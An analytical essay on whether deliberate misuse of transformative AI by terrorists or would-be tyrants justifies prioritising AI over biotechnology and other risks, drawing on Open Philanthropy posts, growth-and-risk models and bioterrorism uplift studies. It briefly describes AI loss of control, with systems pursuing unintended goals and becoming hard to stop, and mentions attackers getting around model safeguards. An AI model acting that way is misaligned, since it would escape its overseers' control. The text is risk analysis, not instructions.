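# Misuse of transformative AI by bad actors as a reason to put AI ahead of other technologies

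## What does the argument say?

Misuse of transformative AI is the deliberate use of very powerful artificial intelligence to cause mass harm or gain illegitimate power. Examples include a terrorist group using AI to design a weapon and a ruler using it to make opposition impossible. People who study global catastrophic risks (risks large enough to damage human civilisation worldwide) usually discuss misuse alongside the danger that advanced AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended.

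Holden Karnofsky set out a short version of the argument in May 2016, in two posts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He gave misuse as one of the reasons the organisation planned to make AI a major priority that year. Like engineered viruses and nuclear warheads, very powerful AI could do great damage in the wrong hands. Money and expert attention that go to AI can't also go to those other threats, so the question is whether misuse justifies giving AI *more* attention than other powerful technologies.

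### How large a change "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative under it if at least one of these descriptions fits:

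- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

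Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. Neither requires a machine that resembles a human mind. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could qualify even if it were poor at most other things. This matters for misuse because a would-be dictator only needs a machine that is extremely good at the tasks that help him.

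Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought that readers tend to underestimate the size of the change Karnofsky had in mind. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. Muehlhauser added that developments in AI over a few decades might make the kind of transition Karnofsky had in mind more or less inevitable well before most people felt its effects, much as the eventual results of industrialisation may have been nearly certain by 1810.

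### From faster science to permanent harm

Open Philanthropy's 2015 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary review that the organisation calls a "shallow investigation", considered how states or other groups might use AI as a weapon or a means of social control. Governments could use it to analyse the huge volumes of data that surveillance produces, and cyberattacks could become a military or terrorist threat. An AI system might also take over the management and strategy of a country's military operations, and a rival that expected this might react in ways that destabilised nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. The review rated such dangers as potentially as important as loss of control,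 but left their relative size for further work.

The second of the 2016 posts, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more general mechanism. He wrote that AI could enable or speed up the development of one or more enormously powerful technologies. Authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seeking individuals or institutions could then get hold of these technologies and do "nearly limitless" damage, which might include long-lasting or permanent effects on the whole world. In his account, the damage has no obvious limit only if AI accelerates a powerful enough technology by a large enough amount.

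Karnofsky makes this argument in a handful of sentences and doesn't say which technology he means, how it would reach a terrorist group, or why defenders with the same AI would fail to keep up. His list of bad actors also groups together people with very different aims. A terrorist who wants mass death and a ruler who wants a docile population would use different tools. Mass death could do permanent harm if civilisation never recovered, and tyranny could if nobody were ever able to remove the tyrant.

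Karnofsky also cautioned that misuse scenarios should not dominate thinking about AI's consequences "any more than for any other powerful technology", though he thought it worth asking whether people could do anything now to prepare. In context, this is partly a reminder about benefits, since he expected the effects of AI progress to be good by and large. But taken at face value, the comparison also puts AI on a level with other powerful technologies as far as misuse is concerned. The passage gives a reason to worry about AI misuse, but no reason to worry about it more than about the misuse of biotechnology, so the argument for putting AI ahead because of misuse needs a further reason.

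### Misuse and loss of control

Karnofsky divided the risks of AI into misuse, accidents and other risks. In an accident, an AI system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down rather than the one they intended, and becomes so capable that its behaviour is hard to predict or stop. Later writers mostly call this misalignment or loss of control. Karnofsky guessed that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely overall, but perhaps likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. The other risks were side effects of widespread use, chiefly lost jobs and greater inequality. He tentatively gave these less weight because he expected them to develop gradually, fall short of a global catastrophe and be somewhat less neglected.

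Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, distinguished misuse from loss of control more sharply. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), his example of misuse is a government or company that gains a strong advantage in AI and uses it against the interests of most people. Misalignment, as he describes it, means that people come to act on the world mainly through AI systems that don't reliably do what their operators intend. A rough test is whether the system did what the person in charge of it wanted. A dictator's surveillance system that works perfectly is a case of misuse. Making AI completely obedient would solve the problem of control, but it wouldn't stop the dictator and might give him a more dependable tool. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) similarly says that human choices could still lead to catastrophe even after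 researchers solved alignment. So evidence for loss of control, however strong, doesn't support the argument from misuse.

Some authors define misuse more broadly. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts every catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including wars that escalate because automated systems miscalculate and infrastructure that collapses because companies connected fragile AI systems too quickly. Misuse looks considerably more probable on this definition, but much of the added probability comes from careless people. Karnofsky's argument is about people who intend harm or domination, so the careless cases don't support it.

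Writers still used different terms for these risks ten years after the posts. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reported that the dangers he listed include "autonomy risks" (roughly, loss of control) and two kinds of misuse, one for destruction and one for seizing power. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reserves "catastrophic misuse" for harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and treats concentration of power among a few people as its own category. Karnofsky's category covers both. It is probably wise to assess the evidence for each separately, because we can infer little about how AI would help a president with an army from a finding about how it helps a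 lone terrorist.

### Three tests and a probability

Open Philanthropy chose which problems to work on by their importance (how many people they affect and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about them) and tractability (how much additional work would help). Karnofsky rated the risks of advanced AI as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He thought transformative AI might easily be more than a hundred years away, in which case early work could be futile. By 2016 he had changed his mind, mainly because he could name several technical problems relevant to accidents. He had less to offer on misuse. He hoped that institutions with policy expertise would think through possible scenarios, perhaps starting from surveillance and drones, but his belief that useful work existed was preliminary. He also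 feared that attention to misuse might provoke premature regulation. A year later Dewey reported that tractability looked higher than before. But he placed misuse on the strategic side, where he admitted that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build a field at all, since no academic discipline already had people with the right mix of knowledge. Tractability was therefore rated favourably for AI as a whole, but lower for misuse.

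The importance rating relied on Karnofsky's forecast of a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also put the probability at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would put the probability at 1% or more. He acknowledged that his evidence was soft. The survey he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were fairly junior AI researchers, including Amodei.

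Karnofsky had criticised "Pascal's Mugging", in which a tiny invented probability of an enormous outcome determines what to do, and thought his own case was different. His inquiries could have lowered his probability estimate but had not. He also gave low probabilities elsewhere, putting the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% or less.

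Karnofsky then used the forecast in an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. He compared AI with the American policy issues that Open Philanthropy had also explored, and judged that AI's much higher stakes more than made up for having only a 10% chance that the work would prove relevant within twenty years.

Here is how that might go with some invented numbers. Suppose a grant could raise the chance of a domestic policy reform by one percentage point, and let the value of the reform be 1. The grant is worth 0.01. Suppose next that a catastrophe through AI misuse would cost 1,000 on the same scale, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, and that if it arrives, misuse leads to catastrophe 5% of the time. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. A grant that removes 1% of this loss is worth 0.05, or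 five times the reform grant. (With the 1% floor instead of 10%, it is worth 0.005 and the reform wins.)

The AI grant does worse when compared with pandemic prevention instead of the reform. If an engineered pandemic would also cause a loss of 1,000, has a 2% chance of happening in the same twenty years, and a grant could again remove 1% of the risk, that grant is worth 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.2, four times the value of the AI grant. These numbers are only illustrative, and different ones would reverse the order. But while enormous stakes easily put AI ahead of an ordinary policy issue, they don't put it ahead of a cause with equally enormous stakes. That ranking depends on how probable each catastrophe is, how much worse one is than the other, and how much of each risk the money can remove. Karnofsky's post gives a probability that transformative AI will arrive but not that anyone will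 misuse it catastrophically, so the 5% in this example does not come from his text.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for putting AI first because of misuse needs five claims:

1. AI could greatly increase what a person or group is able to do.
2. Some of those who gain this power would use it for mass harm or domination.
3. The resulting harm could be vast and permanent.
4. Such harm is likelier, sooner or worse through AI than through other technologies.
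5. Extra work on AI would reduce the risk by more than the same work would elsewhere.

Premises 1 to 3 restate Karnofsky's misuse passage. If they hold, AI misuse is an important problem, but they can't show that it is more important than other problems. The same three claims can be made about biotechnology. It could greatly increase what a small group can do, some people would use it to kill, and the harm could be vast and permanent. Most people who accept the claims about AI would accept these too. Any reason to put AI first therefore has to come from the comparisons in premises 4 and 5.

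In support of premise 4, Karnofsky said he could think of no other development that seemed equally likely to be as transformative on a similar time frame, with so wide a gap between the best and worst outcomes. (His earlier post had weighed several rivals and made an exception for pandemics on the question of likelihood.) But that judgement is about AI as a whole, including accidents and benefits as well as misuse. Even if it is right, AI might deserve first place for reasons other than misuse.

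Karnofsky himself later raised an objection to premise 4 on his blog, Cold Takes. Perhaps AI will mainly speed up science, so that people get the same future they would have had anyway, only earlier. In that case weapons and vaccines both arrive sooner, and nothing about AI calls for special preparation. *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* treats this conclusion as a good starting point but rejects it, partly because the acceleration might be very uneven. If AI can pack hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months, a country or coalition that gets there a few months early could be, in effect, centuries ahead of everyone else. The essay also raises the opposite worry, that dangerous capabilities might spread too widely before anyone has assessed them. If either worry is right, the earlier arrival described in premise 4 matters less than it appears to. The danger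 would come mostly from who gets the technology first, or from how many people get it before defences exist.

Premise 5 had the least support in 2016. Karnofsky argued that there was useful work to do, and he committed more to AI that year than to Open Philanthropy's other focus areas, mostly in senior staff time and not necessarily in money. He didn't compare a year's work on AI misuse with a year's work on, say, securing laboratories. Yet where the next dollar should go depends on premise 5, and premise 4 matters largely because it gives some reason to expect premise 5 to be true. Premise 4 could be true and premise 5 false. If AI were the greatest source of new danger from terrorists, but only because it helped them make pathogens from synthetic DNA, checks on who orders the DNA might remove more of the risk per dollar than any change to the AI. The reverse is also possible, because a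 smaller danger can be much cheaper to reduce.

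## Would AI speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies?

The most complete recent version of Karnofsky's argument that AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies is 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025), a profile from an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do scientific research, at first under human direction and perhaps later on their own.
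2. Their work adds so much to the world's research effort that decades of discovery take only a few years.
3. Some of the discoveries make new weapons possible, or make known weapons easier to build.
4. Governments take as long as ever to agree on laws, treaties and defences, so for a time the weapons exist with little to control them.

### Why a century might fit into a decade

For the second step, 80,000 Hours quotes Amodei's prediction that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines whether similar compression is feasible across technology as a whole.

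Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. In early 2025 the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Extra effort produces less and less progress, because people make the easy discoveries first and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

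All of this applies only once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which they expected within two decades. The calculation also leaves out physical experiments.

The fourth step relies on what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which events speed up but people don't think or negotiate any faster. If the events of 1925 to 2025 were squeezed into ten years, Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. For people, it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

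### Which weapons?

80,000 Hours worries most about biological weapons, since a pathogen copies itself and can spread before anyone notices it. AI design tools might let skilled attackers rewrite a pathogen's genome to make it deadlier, more contagious or better at evading immunity, and automated laboratories could reduce the amount of hands-on skill that an attacker needs. (How much AI already helps unskilled people is a separate question, which researchers test in uplift trials.)

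80,000 Hours thinks that even the most damaging cyberattacks wouldn't come close to causing human extinction. They matter because they could lead to something worse, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or giving a group the information it needs to make a bioweapon. So anyone who adds up the risks from cyberattacks, pathogens and nuclear weapons separately will count some catastrophes twice.

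AI could also speed up the invention of weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Physicists first theorised about nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. 80,000 Hours mentions atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) as one candidate. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen human-made danger causes an existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord's estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't measure how much AI would add to the risk.

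The 80,000 Hours profile rates rogue states and terrorist groups as less likely than large companies and major powers to control an AI that can invent new weapons of mass destruction, though they might steal one, get around its safeguards or use an open-weight model. It describes an arms race between states as the more likely danger. AI might also help prevent an arms race by making nuclear false alarms rarer or agreements easier to verify, and 80,000 Hours is uncertain whether AI will make conflict substantially more likely in the short term.

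### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn to explain why more invention could be bad even if most inventions are good. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

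He uses nuclear weapons to illustrate this luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have kept the secret or confiscated all the glass, and a small fraction of people would have used the method out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

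Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation when vital national interests are at stake.
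- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. (His remedies are far stronger policing and global governance.) He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

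| Type | What the technology does | Bostrom's example | Does someone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes |
| 2a | Gives powerful actors strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Usually |
| 2b | Gives very many people reasons to do slight harm that adds up | A far worse version of global warming | No |
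| 0 | Carries a hidden danger that nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | No |

Misuse covers type 1 and most of type 2a. Type 1 depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is, so a very destructive weapon can qualify without being trivially easy to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. AI could therefore create a type 1 vulnerability in biology even if making the weapon remained fairly hard.

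Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability opens when people discover a dangerous method and closes when protection against it becomes affordable, if it ever does. So faster invention isn't obviously worse, because it would bring the dangerous technology sooner but might also bring the protection sooner.

### Does speed itself add risk?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to study this and separates two kinds of risk. State risk builds up with every year that the world spends at a dangerous level of technology, as it does while nuclear arsenals are kept ready for use. Transition risk comes from developing each new technology, as in Bostrom's urn.

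If all the risk is state risk, going faster can only help or make no difference. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all the levels, so passing through a dangerous level in half the time halves its contribution. If the risk at one level were, say, 0.1% a year, a world that took a century to pass through it would have a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, against 1% for a world that took a decade. Going faster only helps if technology eventually brings the yearly risk down towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed.

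For transition risk, by contrast, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk depend on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. Faster development raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

Here is an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the next century of progress contains 20 dangerous inventions and that each has a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, whether the inventions arrive over a hundred years or over ten. Now suppose that the rush leaves people too little time to prepare, so that each invention carries a 2% risk. The total becomes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. (A tenfold increase in speed that quadruples the risk per invention corresponds to a ζ of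 about 1.6.)

The real world presumably has both kinds of risk, so the table adds a background risk of 0.1% a year from existing dangers.

| Time taken | Risk per invention | Total from inventions | Total with background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.5% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| 10 years | 2% | 33.2% | 33.9% |

If preparation doesn't suffer, the fast world is clearly safer. It becomes more dangerous than the slow one only if the risk per invention nearly doubles, to almost 1%. So the accelerator argument requires showing that defences would lag by enough to outweigh the benefit of leaving today's dangers behind sooner, not just that there would be many inventions.

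### Would defences lag?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect defences to keep up. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more income for safety. If governments respond sensibly, risk first rises with technology and then falls. In one of their illustrations, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. But they also accept that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

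They also construct a case in which acceleration is fatal. Suppose that the yearly risk equals the danger from technology multiplied by the share of it that protective measures fail to stop, and that this share is inversely proportional to the square of the time elapsed, however fast technology advances. If the danger grows more slowly than the time elapsed, the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive. If acceleration makes the danger grow faster than that, the total risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about slow institutions amounts to claiming that the world is at least partly like this case.

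The result about wealth depends on governments choosing policy well, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn it. Rivalry between countries is some reason to expect bad policy. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of the model, pointed out that a country may spend money on dangerous technology because it fears conquest, however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risks, and finds that the yearly risk of extinction rises when growth accelerates. Both models come close to assuming their conclusions, this one by assuming no effort to reduce risk and the other by assuming optimal policy.

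In the model of state risk, everything also speeds up evenly, but AI would probably speed up some fields more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. That could be dangerous, because designing a pathogen may be partly a computational problem, while a new vaccine still has to go through trials in people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

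### What AI has done for science

The evidence that AI speeds up research is strongest for particular tasks. 80,000 Hours relies mainly on two examples. One is GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions that non-experts can't answer even with Google. GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, but by early 2025 the best models scored above human experts. The other is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which won its creators a Nobel Prize. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, it has predicted more than 200 million structures, in some ways equivalent to millions of years of experimental work by researchers.

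Biology did not advance by millions of researcher-years as a result. A protein's shape is only one of the many pieces of information that a new drug or weapon requires, and once AI can supply it easily, the other steps determine how long the work takes. The test scores are also hard to interpret. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which shows very little about whether it can practise law. Science exam scores likewise show very little about whether an AI can do laboratory work.

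Research on AI itself gives somewhat better evidence, since the tasks are closer to the real job. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by March 2025 the best systems matched experts at improving machine-learning programs when both had up to about four hours, and that the length of task the systems could usually complete was doubling roughly every seven months. They were weaker on long, open-ended problems. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these results are a minimum. But they may not carry over to weapons, because researchers can't test a new pathogen or missile just by running it on a computer, as they can a change to a program.

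### Do laboratories and factories set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection more general. They argue that inventing AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through society each have their own speed limit. Electric generators had been in commercial use for nearly 40 years before they showed up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because every trial on a real road could hurt someone. They expect hard limits on the speed of gaining new knowledge about people and societies, from drug testing to economic policy, since society won't and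 shouldn't allow rapid experiments on people.

They add that the argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. As they put it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it, which leaves many points at which to intervene. (Their policy advice is mainly to make society more resilient.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that physical work would slow progress down, but doubt that it would prevent a century of progress in a decade. Their first reply is that overall progress is an average, so huge advances in mathematics and computing could make up for no progress in medicine. That may be right about progress in general, but it doesn't help the argument about weapons much, because a bioweapon needs progress in biology, and the average could be high without any.

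They also argue that with so much thinking available, AI could plan every experiment with extreme care, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and direct human workers who run many others in parallel, until robots take over that work. To allow for physical delays, they raise their estimate of the increase in research effort needed for a compressed century to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario. This reply is more relevant, but their allowance for delays is a guess. More thinking doesn't make an animal grow faster or shorten a disease's incubation period, so in some fields the increase needed could be much larger.

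A better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for misuse, is that most of their evidence concerns technologies spreading across a whole economy through cautious, law-abiding organisations. A weapon can do enormous harm after one project succeeds. A terrorist group won't ask for a regulator's approval, and a government can exempt its own secret programme. Some of these limits therefore slow defenders more than attackers. For example, a vaccine has to pass trials and then reach billions of people, while a contagious pathogen spreads by itself.

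Attackers still need materials and equipment. In the nuclear case, scarce material did little to delay a determined industrial power, but it seems to have kept small groups out altogether. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States used its own, and Bostrom reports that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one. An AI that sped up weapon design would probably help states first, since they already have the laboratories, materials and staff to build what it designs. Small groups would gain most from weapons that need little equipment, so the danger from them depends largely on how hard biological weapons are to make.

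## How much does AI help terrorists and other small groups?

One way to estimate the danger from small groups is to multiply four numbers: how many people want to kill on a huge scale, what share of them can make a serious attempt, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how many people a successful attack would kill. AI would mainly change the second and third.

Suppose that 1,000 people will want to cause mass deaths in the next decade. If 1% of them can make a serious attempt, there will be ten attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100,000 deaths. The table adds two ways AI might change this. All the numbers are invented.

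| | Share able to try | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1% | 10 | 1% | 100,000 |
| AI helps people to start and to finish | 3% | 30 | 2% | 600,000 |
| AI mostly helps people to start | 3% | 30 | 0.5% | 150,000 |

In the last row, many of the new attackers can start an attack but still can't finish it, so the average attempt is less likely to work. The expected toll rises by half instead of sixfold.

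How much AI raises an attack's chance of success also depends largely on whether it helps with the step that has been stopping attackers. If an attack has five steps, and attackers complete four of them 90% of the time each and the fifth only 1.5% of the time, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. An AI that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to just 1.5%, whereas an AI that made the hard step ten times likelier to work would raise it to almost 10%.

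### Why have there been so few attacks?

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the AI news publication Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the simplest explanation, that hardly anyone wants to commit one. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

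People with the ability to kill may also be less likely than others to want to. Becoming a virologist takes years of steady work among colleagues, and most people who manage it have a career and a normal life to lose. Someone consumed by a wish to kill strangers is less likely than average to get that far. If so, even fewer people have both the ability and the wish than the rarity of each would suggest.

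Amodei fears that AI will break this link, because anyone can rent a capable AI without first spending years in a laboratory. He expects that if enough malicious but otherwise average people get an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. The 10,000 new PhDs a year are only a partial answer to him, because they are evidence that ability alone rarely leads to an attack, but little evidence of what people who already want to attack would do if they had the ability. Batalis adds that with so few cases, it's hard to know whether a lack of knowledge has held people back at all.

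The most informative case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had the motive and plenty of money. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and concentrated first on biology. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult released large amounts of a toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and severely injured 50.

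In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau concluded that biological weapons capable of mass casualties may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had claimed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, later led a study based on interviews with members of Aum Shinrikyo, some of them on death row. He attributed the difficulty to the practical skill required. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study, he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

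This is reassuring if AI can only supply recipes, but less so if it can also coach people through the practical work. Aum kept trying for years, and Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, found that repeated failure did not dissuade it. An adviser who could explain why each batch had gone wrong might have helped such a group a lot. Help with planning might have too, since David Manheim, who founded a biosecurity research group, told Transformer that the cult never worked out how and where to release its weapons effectively. But Aum is only one group from the 1990s, so its case should not be given much weight.

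### An estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) uses estimates based on past cases, interviews and forecasts instead of invented numbers like those above. Its model covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti uses it to estimate what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. AI would pass the first if a randomised trial found that it enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus. It would pass the second if it helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts rated satisfactory.

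Righetti's central estimates for the people involved are as follows.

| Group | Size | Could make a virus in a laboratory: now | Same, with AI | Would try in a given year: now | Same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
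| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

After allowing for obstacles outside the laboratory, Righetti estimates that AI raises the number of people able to engineer a virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that AI makes people outside the PhD group twice as likely to try. If an epidemic takes off, his central guess is 2.5 million deaths. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and to 50,000 if AI also helps attackers identify new dangerous viruses.

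These figures assume that nobody adds any new safeguards, and they are very uncertain: the 90% range for the yearly risk with AI is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) reviewed the model and estimated a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. The most uncertain input is probably the number of people who would try. If the true number is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, the risk is also a tenth as large. Testing AI systems can't determine that number, though a laboratory trial can measure how much AI improves people's skill.

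### The laboratory trial

Until recently, there was little good evidence on how much AI helps terrorists and other small groups. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found that they were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods. The few that involved hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were very short.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues then ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with Righetti as a senior author. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus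 from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

A random half of the participants (76) could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

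Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). Among all participants, the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any individual task. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

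Because so few people finished, the main result is weak evidence about moderate effects. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either seriously reducing people's chances or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

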